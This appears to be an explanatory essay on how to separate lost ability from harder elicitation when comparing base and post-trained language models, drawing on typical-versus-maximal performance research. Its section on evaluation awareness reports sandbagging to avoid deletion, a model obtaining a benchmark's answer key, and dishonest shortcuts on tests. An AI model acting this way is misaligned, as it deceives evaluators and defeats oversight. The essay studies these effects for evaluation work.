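# Typical and maximal performance in judging what post-training costs or hides

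## Post-training, and the difference between what people usually do and what they can do

Psychologists distinguish typical performance, how well a person does under ordinary conditions, from maximal performance, the best the person does under conditions meant to bring out full ability. The distinction comes from personnel testing, where an employer may test an applicant for an hour but wants to know how well the applicant will work for years, which the test may predict poorly. Researchers face a similar problem when a language model scores lower on some test after a developer trains it further to act as an assistant. The extra training may have destroyed an ability, or the ability may survive but take more effort to bring out.

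In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) report a gap of this kind. They gave GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school arithmetic word problems, to two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B: the base model, which had learned only to continue text, and the chat model, which Meta had trained further to answer users. Each version got 20 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was right (a measure called pass@k, here with k = 20). The base model solved 90.82% of the problems and the chat model 58.15%. Putting eight worked examples before each question narrowed the difference from about 33 percentage points to about 4, with the base model solving 95.37% and the chat model 91.51%.

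The chat model was the same in both runs, and eight worked sums can hardly have taught it arithmetic, so most of the original 33-point gap was not lost ability. The remaining four points might be a real loss, but the two versions did not take the test on equal terms. For the base model, the researchers varied the 20 attempts by starting each with a different first word, and they had a second, small model pick the final answer out of the text. The chat model had to put its answer into a rigid data format called JSON. It also ran at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature sets how much chance enters into the choice of each word, and at that setting many of the 20 attempts must have been nearly identical, which lowers the chance of getting at least one right, as the measure required. A comparison at matched effort would give each model the same amount of help in the form that suits it, and this one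 did not. Munjal and colleagues also make no claim about what in the training caused the differences. Base models do not always do better, either. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of knowledge about real-world statistics, the chat model did as well as its base or better in every family compared.

### From base model to chat model

A developer begins by training a network only to predict the next word in a huge body of text from books, articles and websites. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), the model learns the statistical regularities of language and a great deal about the world from this training. This phase is called pretraining, and it produces the base model.

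A base model continues documents, which makes it awkward to question. If someone types in a single arithmetic problem, the model may continue with another problem, because such problems often appear in worksheets on the web. The usual remedy is to make the prompt (the text the user supplies) look like a document in which the answer comes next, for example by giving eight problems with worked solutions and then a ninth followed by a blank. The examples show what sort of text the model is continuing, without changing the model itself.

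Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining, and it usually has several stages. The first is instruction tuning. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes how each training example pairs an instruction I with a desired completion C, made up of words C₁ to Cₙ, and how training raises the probability of each word Cᵢ given the instruction and the preceding words of the completion. This is still next-word prediction, but every document now consists of a request followed by a good response, so a request alone becomes enough to prompt an answer. In the second stage, developers train the model on preferences. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Many developers add a third stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct results on tasks that can be checked, such as maths problems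 with known answers. The result is a chat model, which takes instructions in plain language.

Each stage of post-training changes more than a model's tone. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested how well a model could answer at random in stated proportions, for instance A 70% of the time and B 30%, at each stage of the post-training of OLMo 2, whose whole training pipeline is public. They called the model 200 times per target and measured the distance between the requested and actual proportions, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. Averaged over five targets, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, which was already not very good. It rose to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. The decline does not seem to come from additional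 training in general. In the Qwen2.5 family, the distance was 0.203 for the base model, 0.168 for a version with extra pretraining on non-instruction text, and 0.540 for the chat version.

This problem also had a workaround, though a less satisfying one than the eight worked examples. Jang and colleagues asked OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o for the 70/30 split and got A in all 200 calls. Seven other ways of asking, including demonstrations and step-by-step reasoning, barely helped across their five targets. Yet when they asked GPT-4o to write down the proportions in a single reply, it was almost exactly right. Jang and colleagues accept that describing a distribution is easier than drawing from it. GPT-4o also has no public base model, so the result cannot show what post-training did to it. Still, how serious the failure is depends on what one counts as the ability. It matters to someone who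 needs a random draw from each call, but hardly at all to someone who can ask for the proportions once and pass them to an ordinary random-number generator.

An alignment tax is a loss of capability attributed to training a model to be helpful, honest or harmless. Elicitation means bringing out an ability through better prompts, examples, tools, more attempts, more computation, or some further training for that purpose. Any claim about an alignment tax compares scores from before and after training, and each score depends partly on how much elicitation was used. Llama 3's tax on arithmetic was 33 points with no examples in the prompt, but only four points with eight examples. The same uncertainty worries people who test models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, because a low score is reassuring only if a more determined user could not raise it much.

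### What a person can do and what a person does

Lee Cronbach, an American psychologist who wrote a standard textbook on testing, sorted psychological tests into two kinds. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) traces the scheme to the textbook's 1949 and 1960 editions. In tests of maximum performance, such as tests of intelligence or a particular skill, the examiner encourages people to earn the highest score they can. Tests of typical performance investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". Cronbach's example was courtesy, which an employer wants from an employee in daily work, when she is no longer on her best behaviour.

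Cronbach was classifying the tests that employers use to predict how people will work. In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli applied the distinction to the work itself. They argued that people show maximum performance on the job when they know that someone is evaluating them, have accepted an instruction to do their best, and are measured over a period short enough for them to keep their attention on the task. People show typical performance when they are largely unaware of any evaluation, nobody has told them to try their hardest, and the measurement runs over a long time.

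The conditions are meant to work through motivation, which work psychologists divide into the choices of whether to make an effort, how much effort to make, and whether to keep it up. A worker who knows the boss is watching has little choice but to make an effort. Accepting the instruction to try hard settles how much effort to make, and over a short period persistence hardly matters. If everyone is trying hard, the remaining differences between people should mostly be differences in ability. Sackett and colleagues treated typical and maximum performance as ends of a continuum, so a situation can only be more or less typical than another. Sackett later added that maximum performance is a level a person can produce on demand, which rules out luck. A player who makes seven free throws in ten when concentrating does not raise that maximum by once making ten in a row.

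Sackett and colleagues studied two samples of supermarket cashiers, of 635 and 735 people, from 12 chains. Xu (2010) summarises the study in *Predicting Top Performance*, a thesis on the same distinction among sushi chefs. One sample consisted of new hires and the other of established staff. The study measured maximum performance with a job-sample test and typical performance over four weeks of daily work, recording speed and accuracy in both. The correlations between test and daily work were .14 and .32 for speed, and .11 and .17 for accuracy. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one measure predicts the other perfectly, and 0 that it is no help.) Even at the highest of these correlations, the test accounted for only about a tenth of the differences between cashiers in daily speed, which is surprisingly little for a job as simple as scanning groceries. The measures were reliable, so random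 error can't easily explain the low correlations.

### Watching people search for prices

The cashier study left the explanation untested, because nobody had measured how hard the cashiers were trying. Klehe and Anderson set out to fill that gap in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007). They had 138 participants, mostly psychology students, spend an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer parts in two retailers' online catalogues. The task was easy to learn and deliberately tedious, and eight more volunteers left before the end. Participants worked alone, on a computer with games and an open internet connection, while software recorded what they did. After about 45 minutes the experimenter came back, watched for five minutes, and left. Those five minutes were the maximum condition, which was mild because the experimenter gave no explicit order to work harder and, if asked, only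 mentioned checking how things were going.

Participants still worked harder during the visit, spending 82% of the watched minutes on the task, compared with 70% of the time before it and 59% after. They also clicked faster, and they did not slow down over the five minutes as they did in the longer stretches. They found 0.87 correct prices a minute during the visit, compared with 0.65 before and 0.70 after.

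To see which participants did well, Klehe and Anderson correlated each person's output with two signs of motivation and two signs of ability. The signs of ability were how efficiently people ordered their searches and how they had scored on a short test of relevant knowledge.

| Correlation with correct prices per minute | Before the visit | While watched | After the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the task | .59 | .41 | .55 |
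| Task-related clicks per minute | .41 | .21 | .44 |
| Efficiency of search strategy | .45 | .60 | .40 |
| Knowledge test | .33 | .50 | .25 |

When people were observed, motivation mattered less and ability mattered more, as Sackett and colleagues had predicted. But motivation still mattered. Time on task remained one of the best predictors of output even while people were being watched, and Klehe and Anderson conclude that it may be hard to get a pure measure of ability this way. Conditions that raise effort can apparently also interfere with skill, since people searched slightly less cleverly while the experimenter was in the room than they did later. This may be because an observer is distracting or makes some people nervous.

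Output in the five watched minutes correlated .65 with output before the visit and .49 with output after it. The two unwatched periods correlated .73 with each other, although they were further apart in time. Five minutes is a short sample and so a noisier one, but that does not explain the whole difference. Adjusting for the reliability that Klehe and Anderson report for each period raises the .49 only to about .72, and the .73 to roughly 1.

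A 90-minute task in a student lab is limited evidence of how people perform over a working life. Klehe and Latham studied 167 students on a Canadian MBA course, whose classmates rated them as team players twice: once for a five-day graded project in which everyone knew about the ratings, and once for a whole term of ordinary group study. The two ratings correlated at .34. Ability predicted performance in the project, and motivation added nothing to the prediction. This fits the 1988 theory better than the price-search results do, but the evidence on motivation is weaker, because it came from interviews with only 79 of the students before the course began, whereas Klehe and Anderson recorded effort during the task.

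A meta-analysis by Beus and Whitman (2012) found an average correlation of .42 between typical and maximum performance. The correlation varied with task complexity, the type of performance measure and the study setting. Differences in timing had little effect, which fits somewhat poorly with a theory that lists a short period among its three conditions. Ability was more closely related to maximum than to typical performance, as in the smaller studies.

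If the two sets of scores correlate at .42 and both follow the normal curve, then for two people picked at random, the one who does better in daily work will do worse at maximum effort about 36% of the time. At .14, the lowest of the cashiers' speed correlations, the figure is nearly 46%, close to the 50% expected by chance. So a score from one condition is weak evidence about the other, and people may rank differently in the two. Knowing the average boost does not solve this problem, because a person's ordinary pace does not reveal how much faster that person could work. Klehe and Anderson's participants sped up by a quarter to a third on average when someone watched. Supervisors may be especially easy to mislead, since people work harder when a supervisor is looking. In the cashier study, supervisors' ratings correlated more strongly with speed on the job-sample test than with speed in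 daily work.

The ranking of two models can also change with the prompt, whether or not a program has a maximal performance in the psychologists' sense. Munjal and colleagues also tested the base and chat versions of Qwen3 8B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same arithmetic problems. The base model won by 97.65% to 67.93% without examples in the prompt, but the chat model won by 96.06% to 92.95% with eight examples.

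## Whether a language model has a maximal performance, and how to define a cost relative to it

Adding eight worked examples to the prompt reversed which of the two versions of Qwen3 8B did better at arithmetic. Asking which version is better overall assumes that each has a best performance to compare. The conditions that bring people near their best do so by motivating them, and it is unclear what would count as motivation in a program.

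### What it means for a model to try

Philosophers have long analysed ability with a conditional: a person can do something if they would do it when they tried. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this analysis to machine-learning models. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Mistakes in a badly lit room would not show that Kevin had lost this ability. Correct answers can also mislead, because Kevin may have memorised which vases in the test are fakes. Similarly, a language model can be right by accident. If it is prompted to output 57 whatever the question and then asked for 23 + 34, its answer of 57 is correct but is no evidence that it can add.

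According to Harding and Sharadin, most people in the field work with a simpler idea, that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. This accounts for failures caused by poor conditions but does not rule out accidental successes. An evaluator who searches widely enough for the best prompt may well find one that gives the answers away. Their own definition therefore adds a condition. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across test questions when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing X. The background conditions include the prompt and the sampling settings but not the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. "Trying" is shorthand for producing output that is best explained as directed at doing X, and the definition does not require a model to have anything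 like a will.

Harding and Sharadin suggest altering the question in two ways to check whether an output was an attempt. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The output fails the first check when the prompt demands 57, and it fails the second when the prompt demands a random number between 50 and 60, even if that number happens to be right. An evaluator would put many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest.

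The check can mislead evaluators in a way that matters for safety testing. Suppose a model works out each sum correctly and then adds one. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so they count as failed attempts at the right answer. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model cannot add, when it could hardly make such a regular error without adding. Harding and Sharadin accept that their behavioural check will sometimes be inadequate, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model to determine what an output is directed at.

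Excluding non-attempts also makes a model's ability different from its test score. Suppose a model refuses 20% of the questions on a test and gets 90% of the others right. It scores 72%, but its success rate when it tries is 90%. The 90% may overstate its ability if it refused mostly hard questions, and Harding and Sharadin warn against trusting results from a narrow range of attempts.

On this account, preference training mostly changes how often a model tries. A chat model produces hate speech far less often than its base, yet Harding and Sharadin think it usually keeps the ability. Their reasons are that preference training changes the weights little compared with pretraining, that a small amount of further training easily undoes the change, and that the right prompt gets around it. This argument is persuasive for abilities that a developer meant to suppress, but less so for arithmetic,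 which nobody trained the model to refuse. The point about small changes has also weakened as developers use more computation for reinforcement learning. The distinction between trying and succeeding also helps explain the effects of prompts. Worked examples can get a model to attempt the intended task, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success once it does. Llama 3's recovery on arithmetic with eight examples looks like the first effect, though part of it may have come from seeing the required answer format.

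Perfect suppression is a harder case. If no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say it had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin mention a repair from the philosophical literature, which adds the requirement that the model would succeed by doing something practically available to it, roughly something it has an appreciable probability of doing. With that repair, a model's abilities depend partly on what someone can get it to do.

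Comparing two models fairly then means finding the best conditions for each. HELM, a large suite of benchmarks, used the same prompts for every model, and Harding and Sharadin object that the same prompt may hold one model back more than another. The tradition in psychology is instead to test everyone under the same conditions. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define human intelligence as a "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual and cognitive processes, and define artificial intelligence the same way but with computational algorithms in place of those processes. They distinguish this capacity from the intelligence people typically show, citing a correlation of only about .45 between measured intelligence and habitual intellectual engagement. They also want standardised tests, with the same procedure for every test-taker, so that everyone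 has the same opportunity to perform. Identical procedures give roughly equal opportunities to people who all understand instructions, but not to a base model and a chat model, because the base model has not been trained to follow instructions. Harding and Sharadin's rule therefore seems better here.

### Knowledge that a question fails to bring out

Kevin's case rests on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, and performance as the limited expression of that knowledge in actual use. For example, a tired speaker makes slips without forgetting any grammar. Whether a language model has anything corresponding to this distinction is disputed, and one proposal is that its competence lies in its probabilities.

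A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To test whether it has learned English agreement, one can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". One can also quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared these methods in six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tasks were predicting a word, choosing the more plausible of two words (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), and judging the grammar of sentences shown singly or in pairs. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less the model's answers agreed with its probabilities.

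Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a model gives to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. On their view, a model that fails a question about grammar may still have learned the grammar. They tried only three kinds of question, all without worked examples, so better prompts might have narrowed the difference between the two measures.

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models, arguing that their behaviour directly reflects their competence, so their failures are failures of competence. People can recover from a slip if they get more time. As Hu and Levy read the argument, extra time doesn't help a model, because its weights and the preceding text completely determine its next-word probabilities. That premise is true, but the preceding text can change. Adding worked examples or letting the model write out its reasoning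 before it answers can correct errors without changing the weights. The probabilities are therefore fixed only for a particular text, which is much narrower than an ability.

It is less clear that probabilities are the right measure of competence. *XCOMPS* (2025) treats answers to prompts as performance, patterns of activation inside the network as competence, and probabilities as something in between. Sometimes a prompted answer even shows more competence than the probabilities do. GPT-4o could state the 70/30 split that Jang and colleagues wanted, although the probabilities behind its separate answers must have been far from it. Preference training also works by changing probabilities, so they are a poor neutral standard for judging its effects. They are one more way of eliciting an ability, and a very good one for grammar.

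The effect of an awkward question may also depend on the model. Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure, such as understanding the question or remembering several things at once. These demands are separate from the difficulty of using the ability itself. Bigger numbers make the addition in an arithmetic test harder, whereas word problems add a reading task, so a young child who can add may still fail them.

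Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same pattern in 13 open base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on puzzles both by having them write an answer and by comparing the probabilities they gave to a fixed set of options. For word prediction and grammar, they both asked the models questions and measured their probabilities directly, as in the earlier study. The probability-based methods, which are less demanding, generally gave higher scores, and their advantage tended to shrink as models got larger. This shrinkage was statistically significant in three of the four tasks. The exception was a set of trick problems with a tempting wrong answer, on which larger models did no better than smaller ones. Pythia, a family trained on much less data than the others, also showed a fairly flat pattern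 across sizes in the puzzles and grammar task.

Training time had a similar effect. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B on digit puzzles and word prediction at ten points during pretraining, and both abilities appeared earlier with the less demanding method. A researcher who used only the more demanding method would conclude that the abilities emerged later than they did.

They tested no chat models, but the result suggests how a comparison with base models could go wrong. Answering a direct question is itself a demand, and instruction tuning trains a model extensively to meet it. A benchmark that asks direct questions may therefore show a large gain after instruction tuning even if the model has learned nothing else. Presenting the test as a document to continue would reduce that advantage, though it might put the chat model at a disadvantage.

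### Demands and incentives

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, object to treating an ability as a number that a good enough test could reveal. They treat capabilities as dispositions, which are properties that consist in what a thing would do under various conditions. Glass is fragile even when nobody is hitting it, and we measure its fragility by finding how the chance of breaking rises with the force of a blow. Similarly, they argue, arithmetic ability is a relation between the chance of a right answer and features of the sum, such as the number of steps and digits and how much carrying it involves. They write this as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the features of the situation, π, and the properties of the system, θ.

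A propensity, or tendency to behave in a certain way, has the same form as a capability, but it varies with incentives rather than with the demands that make a task harder or easier. Incentives include how well a user justifies a request and whether there are signs of monitoring. A model might be able to write a phishing email but have little propensity to do so, and a test that measures only how often it wrote one would not distinguish the capability from the propensity.

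Voudouris and colleagues think that neither of the usual methods measures a disposition. The first is the benchmark average, which they compare to taking the temperature of tea with eight unmarked instruments, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of the eight react, the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". The figure rises with heat, but it also depends on which instruments were used. The second method is to search for prompts that provoke harmful behaviour and report the worst case. They call this elicitation, a narrower use of the word than bringing out ability in general. They object that one success under a contrived prompt does not show how close the model is to behaving that way under ordinary conditions.

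Voudouris and colleagues also ask whether a score belongs to the model or to the whole product. A chat product may combine a model with standing instructions, content filters and search tools. They compare the model in such a product to a glass in a protective box, which is just as fragile inside the box as outside it. A researcher who compares a bare base model with a chat model behind a company's filters, and attributes the whole difference to training, overlooks what the filters may contribute.

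Their criticism also applies to alignment taxes. A chat model could get better at short sums and worse at long ones, with no change in its average score. But the remedy they propose needs a theory of which features make a task hard for a language model, and they admit that nobody has a mature one. Until then, comparing two scores on the same questions is still useful, though a loss of seven points on one set of questions might be larger or smaller on another. Their approach is more promising for dangerous abilities, where some tests would be unethical to run. An evaluator could measure how success falls with difficulty on harmless tasks of similar structure and extrapolate. The main difficulty is finding harmless tasks that are similar in the right respects.

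Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn the distinction between capability and propensity into a statistical model. A standard model of test-taking makes the chance of success

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

In this formula θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability always helps. That is not true of a propensity such as willingness to take risks, where both recklessness and paralysis lead to bad choices. They therefore give each question a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, between which lies an ideal band, and make the chance of success proportional to

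σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

with θ now standing for the propensity and a rescaling that makes the peak equal to 1. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1 and the ordinary ability model returns. The width of the band depends on the question. Imagine a model with a liking for red that has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to spoil the choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly.

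Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. One test used 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, so a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge should matter. They measured prediction by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure; guessing scores 0.5. With information about 18 capabilities, the average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.69. Adding how much caution or boldness each question demanded raised it by a little under 0.02. On six ordinary benchmarks not built around a propensity, adding propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor, which was statistically significant, and by only 0.0015 when it was familiar, which was not.

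These improvements are modest, as one would expect if scores on ability tests depend mostly on ability. They matter for comparing versions of a model because post-training aims to change propensities. Training a model to admit uncertainty may lower its score on any test that gives no credit for "I don't know". If an instruction to guess restores the score, the model had become more cautious without becoming less able.

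### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A person has an ordinary way of working, even if it is hard to observe, but a model's ordinary performance depends on what somebody chose for its standing instructions, its temperature and how long it may reason before answering. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026) found that an instruction to answer as a beginner lowered a leading model's score to 0.32, with errors distributed much as a real beginner's might be. Requests for a particular level of performance worked badly. Two leading models told to underperform scored as low as 0.012 on multiple-choice reasoning questions, well below what guessing would give. None of these scores is the model's natural level of effort, though the score under a product's default settings is at least useful information about the product.

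Developers can also retrain a model's weights in a few hours, which has no close human parallel. Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained model as a new one, but accept that success after very little training is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability.

Awareness of being tested is a more awkward difference. In people it tends to raise performance, as it did for Klehe and Anderson's price-searchers, but people sometimes fail on purpose, for example to support a claim of injury. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes how clinicians look for this with forced-choice tests. Someone who does not know the answers will score at chance, so someone who scores well below chance must be using the right answers to avoid them. Clinicians treat such cases as exceptions, which they can usually connect to something the patient stands to gain.

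It is hard to know in advance whether a model's awareness of being tested will raise or lower its score. The think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test and then submitted a failing score. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and Bishop (2025) prove in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* that underperforming on tests can be the best strategy for a rational agent that wants to avoid deactivation. Their proof concerns an idealised agent, so it doesn't show how often real models behave like one.

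A model can also score higher because it recognises a test, without being any better at the ability being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained the benchmark's answers. Harding and Sharadin's definition would exclude these successes, because the model's output was directed at finding the answer key.

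*EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes the capability to recognise a test from the propensity to act on that recognition, and measures only the capability. Twelve models distinguished transcripts of 13 benchmarks from transcripts of real use with an AUROC above 0.75. The evidence on the propensity is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that turned signals of test awareness up or down inside three open models, and the effect on whether they carried out a task differed from model to model. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and correct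 and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved results in opposite directions.

Hsu and Arnesen measured safe conduct, not ability, so their result is only a warning for ability tests. A more recent model may also react differently. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported taking a task designed to tempt models into cheating and adding a line that said it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a dishonest shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's reviewers linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by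 Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, but Anthropic's report on the model barely estimates the size or direction of the effect.

An evaluator can more or less produce a maximum condition in people by announcing a test and asking for full effort, but this does not work with a language model. For a model, the announcement is another prompt, and the evaluator has to measure its effect.

### Splitting a difference in scores

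None of this rules out talking about a model's best performance, provided that the conditions come with it. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol", and a ceiling needs the same qualification. Let s be the score a model gets on a test as somebody actually ran it. Let C be the best score it can reach on that test within a stated amount of effort, which includes at least the effort behind s. The elicitation gap is then

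g = C − s, so that s = C − g.

Writing this out for the base model and the chat model and subtracting gives

s(base) − s(chat) = [C(base) − g(base)] − [C(chat) − g(chat)]
= [C(base) − C(chat)] + [g(chat) − g(base)].

The left side is the apparent alignment tax, which is positive when the chat model scores lower. The bracket with the ceilings is a loss of ability. The bracket with the gaps is a difference in how hard the ability is to bring out, and it is positive when the test as run left more of the chat model's ability unused.

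The two parts can have opposite signs. In the first of two invented examples, a base model scores 62 and its chat version scores 55, an apparent loss of 7 points. With more effort they reach 68 and 70, which are gains of 6 and 15. The 7 points therefore consist of −2 for ability and +9 for elicitation. The chat model has gained 2 points of ability, which the initial scores don't show.

In the second invented example, the base model scores 40 and the chat model 65, so post-training seems to have added 25 points. The ceilings are 78 for the base model and 72 for the chat model, which puts the base model 38 points below its ceiling and the chat model only 7 below. Post-training lowered the ceiling by 6 points, but the scores hide this loss because post-training also brought the model much closer to its ceiling.

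Munjal and colleagues' arithmetic results fit the same scheme. Suppose the permitted effort is 20 attempts per problem, with a choice of zero or eight examples, and let s be the score with zero examples.

| | s, base | s, chat | C, base | C, chat | Apparent cost | Cost in ability | Difference in elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First invented example | 62 | 55 | 68 | 70 | 7 | −2 | 9 |
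| Second invented example | 40 | 65 | 78 | 72 | −25 | 6 | −31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 | 32.67 | 3.86 | 28.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.65 | 67.93 | 97.65 | 96.06 | 29.72 | 1.59 | 28.13 |

Qwen's base model leads its chat model by about a point and a half when each gets its better prompt, whereas the chat model led by three points when both got the eight examples. The base model is therefore better at arithmetic, but only with these few prompts, and the chat model's rigid answer format and very low temperature still counted against it.

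A different menu could give a different answer, so C is meaningful only when the allowed effort is specified. In the first invented example, suppose the ceilings of 68 and 70 came from a week of work on prompts. After one hour, the base model might have reached 66 and the chat model 60. The same seven-point tax would then consist of 6 points of ability and 1 of elicitation. Both calculations are correct, but a company that will spend an hour on its prompts should use the one-hour figures.

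A useful limit on effort lies somewhere between allowing only the prompt already used and allowing unlimited retraining. If only that prompt is allowed, C equals s for both models, so both gaps are zero and every difference in score counts as a difference in ability. If unlimited retraining is allowed, a developer could restore almost anything that post-training had removed, so the comparison would show hardly any loss of ability. The two models also have to be compared at matched effort, perhaps with documents to continue for the base model and plain instructions for the chat model.

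Stating the effort does not make C easy to find. If the limit is a short list of prompts, an evaluator can run them all, though it is best to choose the winner on one set of questions and report its score on another. Otherwise the luckiest of fifty prompts will pass for the best, much as ten free throws in a row might pass for a player's real maximum. If the limit is a week of an engineer's time, nobody can try everything that a week allows, and the search will usually fall short of C by some unknown amount, u. The estimated cost in ability then equals

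[C(base) − C(chat)] + [u(chat) − u(base)].

If engineers fall equally short of both models' maximal performance, the shortfalls cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. But engineers now get far more practice with chat models than with base models. If they miss 5 points of the base model's ability and only 1 of the chat model's, they will understate the cost by 4. Someone testing a single model for a dangerous ability wants to know C itself and has no second score to subtract, so the whole shortfall u stays in the result and makes the model look safer than it is.

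## Benchmark comparisons of models before and after post-training

Studies of the alignment tax seldom measure a ceiling for either model. Most follow a simpler design: researchers run a set of tests on a model before some stage of training, run the same tests afterwards, subtract the second score from the first, and call any drop a tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write this as

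Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; D_eval) − Φ(θ_safe; D_eval).

Here θ_pre is the weights of the pretrained model, θ_safe is the weights after safety training, D_eval is a collection of general tests, and Φ is the score on them. Φ also depends on the prompt, the number of worked examples and the number of attempts, but the formula has no symbols for these. Those choices can account for most of an apparent tax, as they did in Munjal and colleagues' arithmetic test.

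### Early measurements

The term was in use by 2021, when Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. One of their main techniques was a long prompt with sample conversations between a user and a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt did not reduce the performance of their large models.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found clearer losses in 2022, when they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Preference training lowered its scores on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on a test of choosing sensible endings to passages (HellaSwag), and on translation from French. Mixing updates on ordinary pretraining text into the preference training reduced all four losses and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on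 the other three.

In the same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of many sizes to be helpful and harmless. After this training, the small models scored lower on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. Bai and colleagues called the gains "alignment bonuses". Because the gains disappeared when the prompt included examples, the training seems to have made the larger models' abilities easier to elicit without changing the abilities much.

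OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the base model with the preference-trained one on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The averages were 73.7% and 74.0%, so post-training barely changed overall accuracy. But calibration got much worse. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right. On part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-4's average calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

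### Which model counts as "before"

Although Sun and colleagues define the tax relative to the pretrained model, their experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two chat models that Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained. They therefore measure the performance lost by adding more safety training to a finished assistant.

Sun and colleagues attribute part of that tax to interference. A training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the safety loss fastest, which may also raise the loss on general tasks. For a small step Δθ, the change in a general loss is approximately the inner product ⟨g, Δθ⟩, where g is the gradient of that loss, so a step at right angles to g leaves the loss roughly unchanged. They estimate several such gradients from small sets of general data, remove the part of each safety step that lies along them, and apply the rest. They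 say that interference is only one source of the tax and that poorly calibrated refusals and sensitive benchmarks may contribute too.

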